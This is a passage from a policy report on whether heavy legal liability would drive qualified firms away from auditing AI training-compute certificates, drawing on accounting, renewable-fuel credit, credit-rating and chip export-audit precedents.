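A legislature may not be able to make up for a 5% chance of discovery by setting very large damages, because a specialist firm could not pay them and a large firm might doubt that a court would ever impose them. Heavy damages can also make discovery rarer. An auditor that realizes last year's certificate was false has more reason to keep quiet if admitting it would cost $200 million rather than $2 million.

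Random checks like those in Gujarat would increase the chance of discovery. Suppose a regulator picked one compute certificate in five and had a second auditor repeat the work. If the second auditor always found the error, the chance of discovery would rise from 5% to 24%, and the sum needed to make care worthwhile would fall from $200 million to about $42 million. The check would work only if someone had kept the job logs for the whole period and the developer could not choose the second auditor.

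## Whether liability drives qualified firms out

In the previous section's example, even a careful auditor lost money on average if it expected to pay more than $80 million for a discovered error. Audit firms and their allies have long warned that such sums would leave nobody willing to do the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Auditing*, a 2006 paper by the American business lobby, called on policymakers to "help the profession become insurable". For compute certificates, the worry is justified only if all of these claims are true:

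1. One false certificate can cost more than an audit firm can pay or insure.
2. Fees cannot rise enough to cover the risk.
3. The firms that leave are the competent ones.
4. No equally good firm takes their place.

If only bad auditors left, or good ones soon replaced them, a law that drove firms out would do little harm.

### Can one loss destroy a firm?

Lawsuits helped bankrupt Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest American accounting firm, which filed in November 1990. It had revenue of about $345 million a year and faced more than 100 lawsuits over its work. Its managers blamed the cost of litigation, but the firm had also grown quickly through mergers, was heavily in debt to its banks and ran short of cash as the economy weakened. It was an ordinary partnership, so its former partners had to pay creditors tens of millions of dollars of their own money.

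Talley (2006), in *Cataclysmic Liability Risk Among Big Four Auditors*, estimated how likely a similar end was for Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC. Talley first calculated how large a loss would make the partners close the firm, by modelling a senior partner with the deciding vote who can stay and help pay the damages or leave for another firm. A partner who leaves loses about a year's income while looking for work, loses some pension rights and pays a share of the cost of closing the firm. On these assumptions, partners would close a Big Four firm over a loss of between $454 million and $2.15 billion, depending on its revenue. This threshold is only about $150 million more than the partners' combined annual income.

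Talley then estimated how often such losses occur, using securities class actions from 1994 to 2005. Auditors that failed to get the case dismissed typically paid about $13 million, but a few paid many times more. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one of the four firms would close, assuming share prices were about as volatile as usual.

| Loss that would make partners close the firm | Chance within one year | Chance within five years |
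|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 6.5% | 28.6% |
| $1 billion | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| $2 billion | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Twenty years later, all four firms are still in business. If the five-year chances had stayed the same, the $500 million row would imply a 74% chance that at least one firm had closed by now, and the $1 billion row a 27% chance. The first row therefore looks too pessimistic, but the record is consistent with the other two. Talley left out legal costs, lost reputation and most kinds of lawsuit, which would raise the risk, but also ignored anything firms could do to avoid being sued, which would lower it.

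Estimates differ on how likely one of the Big Four audit firms is to collapse. A report by the consultancy London Economics found the danger very real, according to The CFO's *If the Big Four become Three* (2006). The journalist Francine McKenna calculates that none of the four could survive its largest potential claims, though her calculation does not show how likely those claims are to succeed. *The Potential for Catastrophic Auditor Litigation* (2013) used audit firms' own disclosures about settlements and finances, and put the likelihood of catastrophe low in absolute terms.

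The danger is much greater for a specialist compute auditor. If its partners share $5 million a year, Talley's reasoning suggests that they would close the firm over a loss not much larger than that, and a $200 million claim would be far larger. They could easily find other jobs, perhaps with the developers they used to audit.

### Insurance and fees

The Big Four mostly insure themselves, often through insurance companies they own. The Chamber of Commerce took this as a sign that nobody else would cover them. Talley found that very large settlements were not common enough to make insurance impossible in theory. Outside insurers may stay away for more ordinary reasons, such as being unable to tell careful firms from careless ones. Smaller audit firms still buy professional liability insurance.

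If the law required certificates, auditors could probably raise their fees enough to cover their liability. Under strict liability of $200 million, the careful auditor in the previous section would pay an average of $2 million per audit. It could charge $4 million instead of $2 million and earn as much as before. The developer's 175 days of training would cost $168 million at $2 per chip-hour. Most developers would reluctantly pay the higher fee, since it would be 2.4% of the training cost instead of 1.2%.

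An average is of little use to a small firm, however, because the firm cannot survive the year in which a claim arrives. It would need an insurer to spread the risk. And as long as certificates are voluntary, a developer can respond to a higher fee by choosing a cheaper audit or none at all.

### The renewable-fuel auditors

American fuel auditors faced a similar choice in 2013. Oil refiners and importers must show each year that enough renewable fuel has replaced petrol and diesel. They can do so by buying credits, each representing roughly a gallon, from renewable-fuel producers. Some producers had sold credits for fuel that did not exist, so refiners became wary of buying from small producers they did not know. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed two kinds of voluntary audit to restore confidence.

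Under Option A, the auditor monitored the producer's plant continuously. If a credit it had verified turned out to be false and the producer did not replace it, the auditor had to supply a valid one. This duty normally covered at most 2% of the credits the auditor had verified over five years. The auditor also had to set aside in advance the means to pay, in a form it did not solely control. Under Option B, the auditor checked the plant every quarter and the refiner bore the loss above a small allowance.

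EPA's *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014) reports that six auditors registered provisionally during the trial period, four of them for Option A, but only one of the four used it. Option A accounted for less than a fifth of the nearly 480 million credits that auditors had verified or were about to verify by February 2014. Many auditors considered the cost and risk of setting aside the money a major barrier. Small producers said they could not afford the service, and many other commenters thought Option B was rigorous enough.

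The agency therefore stopped offering Option A starting in 2015. Under the current regulations in the eCFR, the producer and the refiner must replace false credits, but the auditor does not have to unless a refiner negotiates that duty by contract. Even so, auditors check only about 8% of all credits, according to the EPA.

The capped sums were not ruinous. An auditor that verified 100 million credits would have had to cover 2 million of them, worth between $1.1 million and $1.4 million at the average prices of one type of credit in 2013 and 2014. Having to lock up money for years seems to have deterred auditors at least as much as the fear of bankruptcy. They also could not pass on the cost, because clients could buy a cheaper audit instead. A compute law would probably have the same result if it let developers choose between an auditor who would pay for errors and one who would not.

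#### Genscape

Only Genscape used Option A. It assured the EPA that its parent, the British media group DMGT, had annual revenue of $2.5 billion and could back Genscape's promise. The EPA's later decision against Genscape, an exhibit in the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit case *Genscape, Inc. v. EPA* (2019), describes what Genscape did next.

In late 2013 Genscape noticed odd truck movements at a Georgia plant owned by its client Gen-X. It suspected that finished fuel was leaving the plant and coming back as raw material, so that Gen-X could claim new credits for the same fuel. Its investigators followed delivery trucks to a pawn shop and back, and found no equipment at the addresses of a supposed supplier. One supplier refused to cooperate. In April 2014 Genscape warned Gen-X that some of its credits might be invalid. That September Genscape formally verified the credits, although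 it was not obliged to. The president of Gen-X pleaded guilty to fraud the following year.

Genscape had verified 71.4 million false credits from Gen-X and its subsidiary. It replaced 1.4 million of them, the number required under the cap. But the cap did not apply to an auditor that had been negligent, made an error or failed to follow its approved audit plan. In 2019 the EPA found that this exception applied to Genscape, revoked its registration and ordered it to replace another 69.2 million. At 2013 and 2014 prices, the first 1.4 million credits would have cost Genscape about $1 million, and the other 69.2 million would have cost $39 million to $47 million.

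Genscape challenged the order and settled in 2022. The EPA reports that Genscape agreed to buy and retire 24 million credits over four years and has since left the business. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Must Improve Controls and Integrate Its Information System* (2023) states that Genscape knew the credits were fraudulent, a more serious charge than the one in the 2019 decision. Genscape said it had acted in good faith and been misled by Gen-X.

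The case does not clearly support either side of the argument. The only auditor willing to accept liability was careless, and its duty to pay did not stop it from verifying credits it had good reason to doubt. It may have expected the cap to protect it. Liability did not clearly drive out a good firm either, because the EPA had already barred Genscape from auditing. As with Germany's caps, the exception for carelessness left the auditor unsure whether it could lose $1 million or almost 50 times as much.

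### Which firms leave

More than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing American public companies after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) compares them with the small firms that stayed. The firms that left were more likely to have avoided reviews by other accountants or broken the new audit regulator's rules, and the reviews and inspections they did undergo were more critical. Their former clients then became more likely to receive a warning from their new auditors that they might not survive. These findings suggest that the weaker firms left and their former clients got better audits.

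However, DeFond and Lennox attribute the exits to the new regulator's inspections, and lawsuits may drive out different firms. Inspections cause the most trouble for firms that do bad work, whatever their size, while lawsuits most threaten firms with substantial assets. A judgment-proof specialist has little reason to leave the market over a possible $200 million judgment, but a firm with $1 billion does, especially if the audit would earn it only $2 million. Without inspections or compulsory insurance, heavy liability could therefore leave developers with the auditors least able to pay damages.

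Laventhol fits neither pattern neatly. It was large enough to be worth suing, but many of the lawsuits alleged poor audits, and the bigger firms that faced similar claims survived.

### Who would replace them

The cost of losing an auditor depends on how many remain. Gerakos and Syverson (2015), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, used American listed companies' past choices of auditor to infer how much each company valued one audit firm over another. They estimated that losing any one of the Big Four would cost these companies the equivalent of $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion, solely because some could no longer hire the auditor they preferred. Weaker competition could also raise fees by about $500 million a year.

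They also found that making companies change auditors could cost more than the loss of a large firm, with a switch every four years costing companies $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion. Regular changes would help to expose undeclared training runs, as the discussion of Andersen suggested, but developers would have to pay for each new auditor to learn their systems. With only two or three qualified firms, developers might also soon run out of auditors to switch to.

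China provides a test of much harsher liability. In November 2021 a court in Guangzhou ordered Kangmei, a drug company that had reported tens of billions of yuan in cash it did not have, to pay about 52,000 investors 2.46 billion yuan (some $385 million). It held Kangmei's auditor, GP Certified Public Accountants, and the partner who had signed the accounts jointly liable for the whole sum. Most of GP's listed clients had already left during the official investigation, so the judgment itself did not ruin its business. Much of the compensation came from Kangmei's bankruptcy reorganisation.

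Chinese audit firms did not leave the market en masse afterwards. The number registered to audit listed companies was growing, mainly because a law that took effect in 2020 had replaced a scarce licence with simple registration. The growth is therefore weak evidence that liability is harmless, and it does not show that the new firms were as good as the old ones.

Independent directors did leave. The court had ordered five of Kangmei's to pay up to 5% or 10% of the damages, as much as 246 million yuan each, for part-time posts that paid roughly 100,000 yuan a year. Within weeks, dozens of independent directors at other companies resigned. Their potential liability was nearly 2,500 times their annual pay, and they could not realistically ask for a raise to match. In the compute example, the $200 million loss is 100 times the auditor's fee, which is still a serious risk but leaves more room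 to negotiate a higher fee.

### Auditors who stay but hedge

Heavy liability can also make certificates less useful without driving any firms out. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, are an example.

An SEC rule had long exempted credit rating agencies from liability for false ratings in registration statements. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 ended the exemption (Law Journal Newsletters, *Civil Liability of Rating Agencies*, 2010). Investors could then sue an agency under section 11 of the Securities Act if it had consented to being named, but Moody's, S&P and Fitch refused to consent.

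The refusal immediately stopped new public sales of many bonds backed by car loans and similar debts. SEC rules in practice required sellers to disclose the bonds' ratings in these documents, and sellers could not do so without the agencies' consent. Within two days of the Act's signing, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would take no action if it left the ratings out. They first allowed this for six months, then indefinitely. The agencies kept rating bonds and earning fees throughout, having refused only the use of their work that exposed them to section 11.

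A compute regulator with three licensed auditors could easily end up in the SEC's position. If all three refused to sign certificates that outsiders could sue over, the regulator would have to stop developers from releasing models, waive the certificate or limit the auditors' liability. The FRONTIER bill offers IVOs immunity, which would limit their liability before any of them had threatened to leave.

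The agencies also became more cautious. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied ratings of corporate bonds before and after the Act. According to Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), the agencies rated bonds below investment grade 20% more often afterwards and gave nearly twice as many false warnings. When they downgraded a bond, prices fell only about half as much as before, which suggests investors learned less from downgrades.

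The threat of lawsuits alone does not easily explain this. The agencies had avoided section 11 by refusing consent, although the Act also made other lawsuits against them easier and increased regulatory penalties. Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies mainly became more protective of their reputations. Whatever the cause, borrowers were harmed too. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar companies without ratings.

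A compute auditor worried about liability could state very wide margins of error, offer only limited assurance, or exclude reinforcement learning from the scope of its work. It could also switch to what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, in which it lists its checks and findings but gives no overall conclusion. If auditors hedged in these ways, an honest developer at 8×10^25 might have to pay for more measurements or train a smaller model to stay well below the threshold.

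A regulator can see that auditors are leaving by counting them, but it will notice hedging only if it reads the certificates closely. A law could prevent most hedging by fixing the level of assurance, the counting rule and the largest permitted margin of error. Some auditors would then decline the work instead of signing something vague. Developers and regulators would at least know which figures nobody was willing to certify, though the refusals would look like a failure of the law.

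### Who could audit compute now

Qualified auditors are already scarce, even without added liability. In Krywko's September 2026 article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Counting operations is a narrower job, but it still requires people who can read a cluster's job logs and recognise a reinforcement learning run, and most of those people work for developers.

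The groups whose work is closest to auditing compute reports are small organisations that test AI models. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, based in London, studies whether models deceive their users, and Transluce, a nonprofit, builds tools for understanding AI systems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

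An assessor inside the company may be well placed to notice 75 days of undeclared training, but it may also become too friendly with the people it is checking. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

None of these groups could pay a large judgment. METR has a few dozen staff and depends on donations, including about $17 million raised in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. Its donors gave that money for research and would hardly want it spent on an investor's damages. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, but that capital is meant for growth. Anthropic was among the investors, so Goodfire could not easily present itself as independent of Anthropic. Groups like these can credibly threaten to leave, since they would also lose little by refusing to sign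 compute certificates and could carry on testing models.

Accounting firms and testing companies have far more money. Deloitte's worldwide revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, although each national firm is legally separate. SGS, a Swiss inspection company, has about 100,000 employees, and Bureau Veritas has more than 80,000. These firms know how to plan an audit, keep records and handle a client's secrets, but few of their staff have worked on training large models.

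| Type of auditor | Main strength | Main weakness | Could it pay $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI evaluators, such as METR and Apollo | Understand frontier models and may already have access | Few staff, little money | No |
| Big Four accounting firms | Audit methods and experience with liability | May also advise or audit the developer | Probably |
| Testing companies, such as SGS and Bureau Veritas | Inspections and technical certificates | Little experience of AI training | Probably |
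| New specialist firms | Can hire engineers who read job logs | No track record, little money | No |

An accounting firm that partnered with a small evaluator would put its reputation and assets at risk for a share of a $2 million fee. It might well decline the work unless it expected larger contracts to follow, and those contracts could compromise its independence.

Brundage and colleagues list both rapid growth in the number of auditors and clear liability rules among the conditions for good AI auditing. Someone deciding whether to start a compute audit firm in 2027, like any insurer asked to cover it, would need to know whether outsiders could sue the firm and for how much. Under present law, the answer would vary by state. That uncertainty could keep out a careful newcomer even if no court ever ordered a compute auditor to pay.

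### Export auditors

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a related profession with more limited accountability. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* describes private, for-profit firms that would check whether exported AI chips were still where they should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, makes only about 1,500 checks a year on all the goods it controls. Under the plan, importers of certain goods would have to hire an accredited auditor, who would visit data centres, count the servers and inspect a few at random.

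BIS would accredit each firm and approve its audit plan in advance, and could penalise a firm that did not carry out the plan. Large accounting firms, testing companies, chip manufacturers and start-ups could all apply. Costs would be low because about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. Grunewald estimates the cost at $2.5 million a year, or about 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme.

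This approach addresses several of the reasons firms leave. An auditor that made all the agreed visits would not face a penalty from BIS just because a smuggler had fooled it. It would know its duties before setting its fee, and an importer could not save money by choosing an auditor without them. The same method could work for compute certificates if the approved plan required the auditor to obtain the job logs for the whole year and account for every large block of chip-hours. In the running example, the auditor who tested only the first 100 days would have broken the plan, but the one the developer deceived with relabelled logs would not have.

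Genscape too had an approved plan, and the EPA ordered it to replace 69.2 million credits partly because it had not followed that plan. If the penalty for missing a step depends on the size of the resulting loss, a compute auditor with an approved plan could still face a claim large enough to close it. BIS could avoid this by publishing a scale of fixed fines and suspending firms that repeatedly skip inspections. It would also have to check some of the auditors' work, because an auditor can falsely report that it visited a data centre. Letting chip manufacturers act as auditors seems unwise, since a manufacturer that reports a diversion may lose a customer.
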